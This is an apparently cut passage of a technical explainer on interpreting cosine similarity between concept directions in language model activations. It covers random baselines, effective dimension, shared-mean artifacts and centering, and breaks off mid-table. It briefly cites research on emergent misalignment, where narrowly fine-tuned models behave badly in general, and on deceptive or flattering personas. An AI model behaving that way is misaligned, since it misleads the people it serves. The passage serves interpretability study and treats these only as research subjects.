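# How to interpret cosine similarity between concept directions in language model activations

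## Concept directions and the cosine between them

In interpretability research, a *concept direction* is a vector that represents a concept inside a language model, such as truth, positive sentiment or a persona the model can adopt. Researchers extract these vectors from the model's activations, then use them to detect the concept or to change what the model writes. To compare two concept directions, they usually report the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two vectors point the same way. How strong a relationship a cosine of 0.3 or 0.8 indicates depends on how the researchers obtained the vectors and on the space the vectors lie in.

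### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*. It is a list of d numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in d-dimensional space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

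Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the activation after layer ℓ is the starting vector plus the outputs of layers 1 to ℓ. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Most directions that researchers compare come from the residual stream.

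Treating concepts as directions goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if a fixed step led from male to female. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalized the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is that feature's strength in the current text. They argue that this format suits neural networks because most of a network's computation is linear. They also argue that a model can store more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap a little, so even unrelated features can have a nonzero cosine.

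This "linear representation hypothesis" has become a standard working assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that models represent every feature as a direction, has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is easy to defend but gives little reason to expect that any particular concept is one. How well a direction fits also depends heavily on how the researcher words the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers that tried to tell black stones from white ones reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent. A concept direction is therefore an approximation, and its quality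 can vary with the concept, model, layer and set of texts.

### How researchers obtain a direction

The simplest method is the *difference of means*. A researcher collects activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it, averages each group, and subtracts: v = μ₊ − μ₋. If the mean activation were (5, 4, 2) on true statements and (3, 2, 1) on false ones, the truth direction would be (2, 2, 1). Researchers can sort the texts in different ways. For example, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts arguments by the model's predicted label rather than the correct one, because it studies which arguments the model classifies as valid.

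A *logistic probe* is a linear classifier that computes a score w·h + b for an activation h and converts it into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. The weight vector w serves as the concept direction, and b is not used. Researchers often divide each activation coordinate by its standard deviation before training, which leaves w in the rescaled coordinates and can change its cosine with other directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divides the weights by the same standard deviations to return them to the original coordinates before computing a cosine. Even in the original coordinates, a probe can tilt away from the difference of means to avoid interference from other features, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*.

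*Principal component analysis* finds directions without labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) popularized using the top component as a "reading vector" for concepts such as honesty. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a variant in which the researcher takes pairs of contrasting inputs, computes the difference in activation within each pair, subtracts the average difference, and keeps the first component of what remains.

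Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many learned features, supply directions too.

To *steer* a model with a direction v, a researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. Braun built steering vectors for 36 behaviors, each from 250 multiple-choice questions. For each question, he recorded the activation once with the answer that matched the behavior and once with the answer that did not. He averaged the differences to get the vector.

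### The cosine and its geometry

For two vectors u and v the cosine is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Take the truth direction u = (2, 2, 1) from above and a second direction v = (4, 0, −3). The dot product is 8 + 0 − 3 = 5. The lengths are √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 and √(16 + 0 + 9) = 5. The cosine is 5 / (3 × 5) = 1/3.

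Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two concept directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and 0.8 to about 37 degrees.

The squared cosine is the share of v's squared length that lies along u. Any vector v splits into a part along u and a part at right angles to u, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of v. In the example, the part along u has length 5 × 1/3 = 5/3, and (5/3)² is one ninth of 5². The share is 0.09 for a cosine of 0.3 and 0.64 for a cosine of 0.8. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 still differ considerably, since the part of one at right angles to the other is 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. The squared cosine is not a share of a concept's meaning, and nothing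 in the formula links it to how much of the model's behavior two directions have in common.

The cosine ignores length because the formula divides by both lengths. Doubling u to (4, 4, 2) doubles both the dot product and the length of u, so the cosine is still 1/3. This is convenient because the length of a probe's weight vector depends on training settings, and in steering α sets the strength anyway. The sign of the cosine, however, depends on which class is labeled positive. If a researcher labels false statements as the positive class, u becomes (−2, −2, −1) and the cosine becomes −1/3, although nothing in the model has changed. A principal component has no natural orientation, so *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* sets its sign by a majority vote over labeled examples. A negative cosine is informative only if both directions follow a stated convention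 for which end is positive.

### Variance, anisotropy and classification

The cosine depends only on the two vectors, not on how the model's activations are spread out in the space. The *covariance matrix*, written Σ, describes that spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Suppose a model had only two coordinates and produced the activations (3, 1), (−3, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first coordinate has variance 5, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The variance along any direction u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. Along (0.6, 0.8), for instance, it is 0.36 × 5 + 2 × 0.48 × 1 + 0.64 × 1 = 3.4. The ordinary cosine gives equal weight to both coordinates, although the activations vary more along the first. *Whitening* the space, which means rescaling it so that the activations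 have equal variance in every direction, generally changes the cosine.

Activations in real models are spread very unevenly across directions, a property known as *anisotropy*. Part of this unevenness comes from a large mean that all activations share. The activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, but subtracting the common part (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models activations as a fixed vector μ plus random noise. Under that model, the cosine between two random activations is roughly the fraction of their squared length that comes from μ. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the effect by the average cosine of random pairs and by the ratio of the mean activation's length to the mean length of the activations. This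 ratio is near 1 when a shared direction dominates, and it is 0.998 for the two activations above.

Anisotropy can also mean that activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a model can have a large shared mean without this. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 across 5,000 random pairs of activations in six representative models. The average was 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, but at the layer examined, two principal components held 98 percent of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477. These cosines are between activations and do not carry over directly to concept directions, because subtracting one class mean from another removes whatever both classes share. They do show that a high cosine can mean little unless the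 usual value is reported.

To test how well a direction classifies examples, researchers score each example by the dot product of its activation with the direction. The *AUROC* is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like the cosine, the AUROC doesn't depend on the direction's length. Reversing the direction in this example changes the AUROC from 5/6 to 1/6.

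### Three questions behind a reported cosine

Papers use the cosine between concept directions for different purposes, often to check whether two methods found the same thing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model is acting as its default assistant persona. They computed it in two ways, as the difference between the default activation and the average over many role-played characters, and as the first principal component of the characters' vectors. Across three models, the cosine between the two was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer, which they considered high. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probe directions for one behavior by a stricter standard, under which a cosine near 1 means the same direction and values well below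 1 mean "genuinely different directions". A cosine of 0.71 is an overlap of about one half when measured by the squared cosine, so the two papers might well describe the same number in opposite terms. Lu and colleagues had further evidence that their two directions matched, since both worked equally well in interventions. The stricter reading assumes that each method would find its own direction again on fresh data, since noise alone can lower a cosine.

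Whether two concepts appear related can depend on how their directions are extracted. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for six related concepts using both mean differences and probes. One principal component accounted for at least 68 percent of the variance in the mean differences in every model, so the six looked almost like a single concept. The probe weights in Qwen3-235B-A22B had cosines of at most 0.15, so the six looked nearly independent. The paper attributes this discrepancy to a signal that the prompt had been modified, which was present in every mean difference but which the probes learned to ignore.

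The choice of texts can affect the cosine just as much. Marks and Tegmark plotted true and false statements about cities alongside their negations. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and aligned later still. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents something like close association between words, which correlates with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated ones like "Paris is not in France". A cosine between two truth directions may therefore reflect how truth correlates with other features in each dataset.

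The third question is whether two directions have the same effect on the model's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a concept can be read from an activation and whether the model uses it to produce its output. A probe is evidence only that the concept can be read. Steering tests use more directly, but the cosine between two vectors doesn't necessarily predict whether they steer alike. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared difference-of-means vectors with first principal components for five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered outputs barely differed. They attribute this to the many directions in activation space that have almost no effect on the output, since two vectors can differ widely along these directions and still produce similar outputs. But the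 outputs would also be similar if neither vector had changed them much. Braun compared steering vectors for the same behavior from seven styles of prompt and found cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors had similar success on average and tended to succeed on the same behaviors, but their effects on individual questions agreed far less, and for some pairs of prompt styles those effects went in opposite directions.

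The same cosine similarity, whether 0.3 or 0.8, can support one conclusion but not another. Its interpretation depends on whether the question is if two methods found the same thing, if two concepts are related, or if two directions have the same effect.

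## What cosine unrelated directions have by chance

All three questions require comparing a cosine against those that unrelated directions have by chance. The distribution of these chance cosines is the *random baseline*. A cosine of 0.3 can be far outside this baseline in one setting and well inside it in another, depending mainly on how many dimensions the directions can spread over.

### Random vectors in d dimensions

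The simplest baseline is the cosine between two random vectors of length 1, u and v, each equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating the space so that u lies along the first axis doesn't change the angle between them, so their cosine equals the first coordinate of the rotated v. This coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

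The full distribution is also known. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle, and rewriting it for the cosine c yields

f(c) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) × (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2).

The first factor, where Γ is the gamma function, only makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second determines the shape of the distribution. In three dimensions the second factor's exponent is 0, so all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 2,046.5, and the density at c = 0.1 is about a billionth of the density at zero. Thordsen and Schubert (2020) show in *ABID* that the distribution is a Beta distribution stretched to run from −1 to 1, with both parameters equal to (d−1)/2. In as many dimensions as a language model has, it is practically normal.

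| Dimensions d | Standard deviation 1/√d | Range that holds 95 percent of cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | −0.071 to 0.071 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | −0.043 to 0.043 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | −0.031 to 0.031 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | −0.022 to 0.022 |

Researchers use this distribution to test whether a cosine is statistically significant. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two directions inside search models, one from irrelevant to relevant passages and the other from human-written to AI-written ones. Its threshold for significance is three standard deviations, which is a cosine of 0.11 in 768 dimensions and 0.033 in 8,192.

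### The best match in a search

The table applies to a single pair of directions that the researcher chose in advance. Often the researcher instead compares one direction with thousands of candidates, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and reports the closest match. The probability that a random cosine exceeds a value t falls roughly as e^(−dt²/2). Among N candidates, about N × e^(−dt²/2) should exceed t. This number drops to one at

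t = √(2 ln N / d),

which is roughly the largest cosine to expect. For 65,536 candidates in 4,096 dimensions, ln N is 11.09 and t is √(22.18/4,096), or 0.074. The formula runs slightly high, and the typical maximum is nearer 0.067. A best match of 0.07 is more than four standard deviations from zero and still nothing more than chance.

Comparing every pair in a set also raises the largest cosine you can expect by chance, because 1,000 vectors form almost half a million pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that the largest cosine among n random vectors in d dimensions is about √(4 ln n / d). For 1,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.08.

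*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) takes 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder learned for the effects of fine-tuning and finds the closest feature of the original model for each. These best matches had an average cosine of 0.071 in 3,584 dimensions. The best of 16,384 random candidates in that space would reach about 0.07, so the average match is no closer than chance would make it. The paper concludes that there is a weak alignment because it compares 0.071 with about 0, the expected cosine for a single random pair. Chance cannot explain the matches above 0.7, but only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of features have one, which is two or three features in each run.

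### Effective dimension

Uniform random vectors are usually too lenient a comparison, because they can point anywhere in the space, while a difference of means points where activations vary. Suppose a researcher labeled texts by coin flip. The two class means would still differ a little, and the covariance of that difference would be Σ/n₊ + Σ/n₋, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts in each class. The difference would therefore tend to lean toward the directions of greatest variance. A second set of coin flips would produce a direction with the same tendency, so the cosine between the two would tend to be further from zero than the cosine between uniform random vectors.

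To calculate how much more, take two independent random vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance Σ. For a fixed x, the average of (x · y)² is xᵀΣx. Averaging this over x gives tr(Σ²), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of either vector is tr Σ. The squared cosine is (x · y)² divided by both squared lengths, so

variance of cos(x, y) ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)².

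The approximation is good when many dimensions contribute to the lengths, since the lengths then hardly vary. If all d dimensions have the same variance, the right-hand side is 1/d, as before. In general, its inverse is the *effective dimension*,

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

the number of equally varying dimensions that would produce the same spread of cosines. Some papers call it the participation ratio. For the two-coordinate activations in the previous section, with variances 5 and 1 and covariance 1, the trace of Σ is 6 and the trace of Σ² is 25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 28. The effective dimension is 36/28, or about 1.3 rather than 2.

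The effective dimension has a simpler form, d_eff = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the principal components' shares of the total variance. A single component with 10 percent of the variance adds 0.01 to the sum, which keeps the effective dimension below 100 however wide the model is.

A given cosine is less unusual if the effective dimension is much lower than d. At d = 8,192, a cosine of 0.3 is 0.3 × √8,192, or about 27 standard deviations from zero. If the effective dimension is 100, it is 0.3 × √100, or 3 standard deviations from zero. Chance then produces a cosine at least that far from zero about once in 400 pairs, so a study that compares 30 concepts with each other, which makes 435 pairs, should expect about one. The largest cosine between one direction and 65,536 random candidates would be about 0.4.

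Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, studied how models represent refusal and moral judgment, and measured an effective dimension of 43 in one set of activations from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. For that dimension, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 1/√43 = 0.15, which puts the 95th percentile of the cosine at 0.25. Cosines between random vectors drawn with the model's covariance had a 95th percentile of 0.26.

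Effective dimension also depends on which tokens the activations come from. In the four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the control token just before the model's reply, and 2.6 to 9.4 times higher on the words of the user's request in the same texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions for refusal and moral judgment, both taken from the control token, had a cosine of 0.32. Activations in that model have 3,584 dimensions, so 0.32 is 19 standard deviations from zero under the uniform baseline. But the 95th percentile for unrelated directions at that token was 0.42, so a cosine of 0.32 is not unusual there.

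Thordsen and Schubert use the relationship in reverse to estimate the dimension of a dataset as one divided by the average squared cosine. The same calculation works for concept directions. If directions for concepts that should be unrelated have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.1, they are as spread out as random vectors in 100 dimensions.

### Choosing a baseline

A study can define "unrelated" in several ways, and each definition excludes a different explanation for a high cosine.

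| Baseline | How to obtain it | What a cosine well above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random vectors | Draw vectors with every orientation equally likely | Chance overlap between arbitrary vectors in d dimensions |
| Covariance-matched vectors | Draw vectors with the covariance of the activations | Overlap due to variance concentrated in a few directions |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and repeat the extraction | Overlap that the texts and the extraction method produce without a concept |
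| Directions for unrelated concepts | Apply the same method to other concepts in similar texts | Overlap common to most contrasts of that kind |

Covariance matching needs only a sample of activations, but it fails when a few outlier dimensions hold most of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson found effective dimensions of 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, using the same kind of activations that gave 43 in OLMo-3. The 95th percentile of the baseline cosine was 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen, so a cosine of 0.8 would look like chance even if the two concepts were related. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the effective dimensions to 89 in Llama and 39 in Qwen, which made the comparison usable again. The concept directions need the same rescaling, which changes the cosine between them as well as the baseline.

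Covariance matching models chance differences of means well, but it can fail for probes. A probe's weights can favor low-variance directions that happen to separate the classes, so they need not follow Σ at all. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because it repeats the whole extraction, whatever the method.

For paired texts, the equivalent of shuffling is to flip the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering experiments, uses this baseline alongside uniform vectors and random vectors within the top eight principal components. It warns that the sign-flipped directions may still resemble the original. This can happen because each pair's difference has a part m shared by all pairs and a part specific to that pair. Random signs shrink the average of both parts by the same factor, so m keeps its share. If m makes up a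 quarter of the squared length of a typical difference, the sign-flipped directions have a root-mean-square cosine of √0.25 = 0.5 with m, no matter how many pairs there are. This makes the baseline stricter than it appears. Subtracting m from every difference before flipping the signs removes its contribution.

Shuffling can also make the baseline too low, if it destroys more than the relationship being tested. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the leading six directions of word displacement in different model families and finds an overlap of 0.698. Shuffling the words across models reduced the overlap to 0.025, which suggests that the families share almost all of this structure. But a second baseline, which kept the size of each word's displacement and randomized only its direction, gave 0.636. That leaves only 0.063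 of the overlap, about 9 percent, attributable to the shared directions themselves.

Directions for unrelated concepts are the most demanding comparison and often the most informative. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted directions for a reckless as opposed to a careful speaker in four subject areas, including medicine and code. Each area yielded a subspace spanned by four directions. The average overlap between areas, measured by squared cosines, was 0.513, or 657 times the value for random subspaces. The same procedure applied to writing style gave an overlap of 0.801. A large overlap across subject areas is therefore not specific to personas, since a formal register looks much the same in medicine as in code. To test whether the persona directions were really style directions, Nadaf measured the overlap between the two and found a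 value of 0.182. This is over 100 times the random value of 0.0016, but far below the 0.513 between persona subspaces from different areas. The comparison suggests that personas involve some style but are mostly something else.

Theoretical and empirical baselines can differ widely. Nadaf also compared the activation shifts caused by three fine-tuned adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on different kinds of bad advice. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90. Uniform random vectors would give 0.014, but random adapters put through the same analysis gave 0.11, because one step of the analysis introduces correlation. The measured similarity is well above both baselines. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the conclusion depends on which baseline is used, because pairs of synonyms in the model Phi-3 were less similar at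 some layers than the empirical baseline, which reached 0.805.

A study that compares two matched sets of directions can keep the directions and shuffle only the pairing. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) takes the cosine between the direction for a class name and the direction for images of that class, and averages it over 200 classes. It then randomly reassigns the classes to the words and averages again. Anything that all word directions share with all image directions contributes to both averages, so any difference between them can only come from the correct pairing.

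### Statistical significance and size

The number of standard deviations indicates whether chance could explain a cosine, but not whether the overlap is large, because even a very small overlap can be statistically significant in a wide model. A result on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in general, shows how much the significance of an overlap can differ from its size.

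Nadaf discusses measurements by Soligo and colleagues (2025) on a model with 5,120 numbers per activation. They compared the difference in mean activation between the misaligned model and its original with the direction that a very small adapter writes into the residual stream. Both directions are associated with the same misbehavior, and their cosine was 0.04. For uniformly random directions in 5,120 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.014, so 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations from zero. About one random pair in 240 would have a cosine at least that far from zero. The overlap is still tiny, since only 0.16 percent of the squared length of one vector lies along the other.

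Other measurements suggest that the two directions are related, even though they barely overlap. When Soligo and colleagues removed the first direction from the adapter's update, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 17 to 13 percent. The downstream differences in activation also grew more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Later layers transform what earlier ones write, so directions that barely overlap at one layer can have overlapping effects in later layers.

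The figure of 2.9 standard deviations is uncertain because it assumes the uniform baseline. With an effective dimension of 100, a cosine of 0.04 would be only 0.4 standard deviations from zero, which is common by chance. Nadaf accordingly uses "near-orthogonal" only to describe the number, not as evidence of separate mechanisms.

The same divergence appears between sets of weights, which have millions of dimensions. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) compares adapters trained for different base models and finds an average absolute cosine of 0.00134. Random vectors with about 14 million entries, the size of these adapters, would average 0.00021, so the measured value is about six times the chance level. Adapters for the same model and task that differed only in random seed had a cosine of 0.424, about 300 times the average across base models. According to the paper, the low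 cosine alone doesn't establish that the adapters function independently.

### Why near-orthogonal concepts are weak evidence

Random vectors in high dimensions are almost at right angles, so a researcher should expect a cosine near zero between unrelated directions. This is a problem for studies that treat right angles as a sign of structure. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues studied the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. They reported that hierarchies of concepts appear there as right angles, so that the step from "animal" to "mammal", for example, is at right angles to the direction for "animal". They measured these angles after whitening the token vectors, which is meant to make unrelated concepts orthogonal.

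Golechha and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same right angles appear where no hierarchy exists. They ran the original code on made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and got the same result. They also found that words for joy clustered around zero on a sadness direction, although they should score negatively if opposites point in opposite directions. The right angles remained even when they replaced the trained token vectors with random ones.

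A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose whitening has turned the vectors for three tokens into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Call all three tokens "bleggs" and the first one a "lant". The average blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Their dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. They are orthogonal because we averaged over a set of orthogonal vectors and a subset of it, whatever the words mean. Whitening can make the token vectors exactly orthogonal only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but with thousands of dimensions the vectors are close enough to orthogonal for the pattern to hold approximately.

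As a control, Park and colleagues replaced the parent concept with a random one, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that this result is nearly automatic. If m is the mammal direction and r a random one, m · r is close to zero, so (m − r) · r is close to −‖r‖², which is always negative. For vectors of equal length, the cosine is near −0.7. The control would therefore differ from the blegg hierarchy as well as from the real one.

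According to this objection, a near-zero cosine is about equally likely whether or not models represent unrelated concepts at right angles, so it can't favor either view. It is informative when a specific hypothesis predicts a different value. For example, a cosine of zero between joy and sadness counts against the idea that this inner product preserves opposites.

Even when the effective dimension is small, a cosine near zero doesn't show that the model has structured two directions to be orthogonal. At the control token in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of at most 0.10 between the refusal and judgment directions, against a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random directions, and took this as a sign that the model actively keeps the two apart. But with an effective dimension of 14.7, the cosine between unrelated directions has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so roughly 30 percent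 of unrelated pairs would fall between −0.10 and 0.10 by chance.

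## How shared means, shared comparison texts and outlier dimensions change the cosine

A random baseline accounts for chance overlap. Some overlap comes instead from how researchers compute the vectors, and more data doesn't remove it. Two vectors can have a high cosine because they share a mean, a comparison group or one very large coordinate, even if the concepts are unrelated.

### The mean that all activations share

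Write two activations as h₁ = μ + x₁ and h₂ = μ + x₂, where μ is the mean over many texts and x₁ and x₂ are the deviations from it. Suppose, to keep the formula short, that both deviations have the same length and lie at right angles to μ. If μ accounts for a share s of each activation's squared length, then

cos(h₁, h₂) = s + (1 − s) × cos(x₁, x₂).

The first term is the same for every pair. At s = 0.95, two activations have a cosine of 0.95 if their deviations are unrelated, 0.99 if their deviations have a cosine of 0.8, and 0.90 if their deviations are opposite. The shared mean compresses the range of cosines from between −1 and 1 to between 0.90 and 1.

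The size of s varies a lot between models and measurements. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports average cosines between random pieces of code of 0.74 to 0.97 across the layers of CodeLlama and 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last activations of different prompts and finds averages of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in Pythia. The code study averages activations over all the tokens of a text, which shrinks the deviations but leaves μ unchanged, and this pooling probably explains part of the gap between the two papers' results.

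A difference of means removes μ only if both classes contain the same amount of it, which requires at least the same model, layer and token position. Suppose μ has length 100 and the positive texts contain 3 percent more of it, perhaps because they are formatted differently. The difference of means then has a component of length 3 along μ. If each concept adds a component of length 1, the directions for two unrelated concepts with this same imbalance have a cosine of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. A researcher can detect this by computing the cosine of each direction with μ, which here is 3/√10, or about 0.95.

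### Directions that share a neutral baseline

Researchers often extract several directions by subtracting the same neutral mean from the mean for each emotion, persona or trait. Let a, b and c be the means for anger, happiness and neutral text, measured as deviations from μ. Suppose that all three have length L and lie at right angles to each other, so that anger and happiness are unrelated. Then

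(a − c) · (b − c) = a·b − a·c − b·c + c·c = L².

Each of the two directions has length √2 × L, so their cosine is L²/(2L²) = 0.5. The three means form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at c, at an angle of 60 degrees.

The artifact grows as the neutral texts get farther from the overall mean. If c is r times as long as a and b, the cosine is r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.2 for r = 0.5 and 0.8 for r = 2. Neutral texts that are unusual, for instance very short or all in one format, therefore make every concept look alike. If a and b have a cosine of ρ and all lengths are equal, the directions have a cosine of (1 + ρ)/2. Two concepts with exactly opposite means would then have directions with a cosine of 0, and a reader could easily mistake them for unrelated concepts.

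The cosine between two concept directions is better compared with cosines between directions for unrelated concepts built against the same baseline than with cosines between uniform random vectors. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero, so it would look significant even if the shared baseline produced it. Drawing fresh neutral texts for each concept removes the sampling noise that the directions share, but it doesn't help much because both samples still have the same underlying mean, c.

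*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) used this design on Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli recorded Moshi's activations on 800 clips for each of four emotions, spoken by ten people, and subtracted the mean for neutral clips. At layer 24, the angry and happy directions had a cosine of 0.69. Under the equal-length assumption, (1 + ρ)/2 = 0.69 gives ρ = 0.38, a much weaker relationship.

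Kuli also split the speakers into two halves and built each direction separately in each half. The angry direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. He attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared speakers. The split can't remove the baseline artifact, because he subtracts neutral speech in both halves.

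The leading direction shared by the four emotion vectors held 61 to 64 percent of their total squared length at the three layers Kuli steered. Four unrelated concepts with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would give (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 62.5 percent. This match doesn't prove that the similarity is an artifact, because sadness was much less similar to the other three emotions, which equal pairwise cosines don't predict. The shared direction also had an audible effect. When Kuli steered toward anger, a classifier of emotional speech gave "happy" an average probability of 0.33 and "angry" only 0.18, whereas random vectors of the same length barely changed the emotion. The baseline may explain part of the 0.69, and a real common factor such as excitement may explain the rest.

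### Directions centered on their own average

One way to remove the shared baseline is to subtract the average of all the concept vectors from each of them. The neutral mean c is in every vector and in their average, so it cancels. But this introduces a different artifact. Take k vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other and subtract their average. The dot product of two centered vectors is 0 − 1/k − 1/k + 1/k = −1/k, and each has a squared length of 1 − 1/k. The cosine of every pair is therefore

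(−1/k) / (1 − 1/k) = −1/(k − 1).

For two vectors this is −1, so centering turns any two distinct concept vectors into exact opposites. It is −0.5 for three vectors, −0.25 for five and −0.01 for 101. A weaker result holds for any concepts, related or not. Centered vectors add up to zero, so the dot products of one vector with all the others must sum to minus its own squared length. Every concept in the set therefore has a negative cosine with at least one other, and this alone doesn't show that the model represents the two as opposites.

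Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, centered persona vectors this way, following the method Lu and colleagues used for the assistant persona. One set had 16 personas, including deceptive ones such as a spin doctor, honest ones such as a fact checker, and the default assistant. Another had 11 personas for studying flattery. Unrelated personas would have cosines of −0.067 in the first set and −0.10 in the second, so the artifact is small. It would be larger in a study of the Big Five personality traits, where the expected cosine is −0.25. Mahadik and Skapars also used the difference between the average deceptive and average honest persona vectors. Centering doesn't change that direction because the subtracted average cancels.

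Centering can also improve steering. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found that directions measured from the average of all class means steered better than directions measured from one neutral class. This held in all three models they tested on AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well a model works a given concept into its answers.

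Centering can also remove something the concepts really share. Kuli tested this by removing the leading common direction from the emotion vectors, and the angry–happy cosine fell from 0.69 to −0.56. Removing that direction is the same as centering when all pairs in a set have the same positive cosine, because the direction is then parallel to the vectors' average. Anger, happiness and surprise made up most of the common direction, and three centered vectors would have cosines of −0.5 whatever concepts they stood for. So the negative value is not evidence that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites.

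The effect on steering depended on the emotion and on how much of the common direction Kuli removed. The table shows the probability that the classifier gave to the intended emotion.

| Steering toward | Whole common part kept | Half kept | None kept |
|---|---|---|---|
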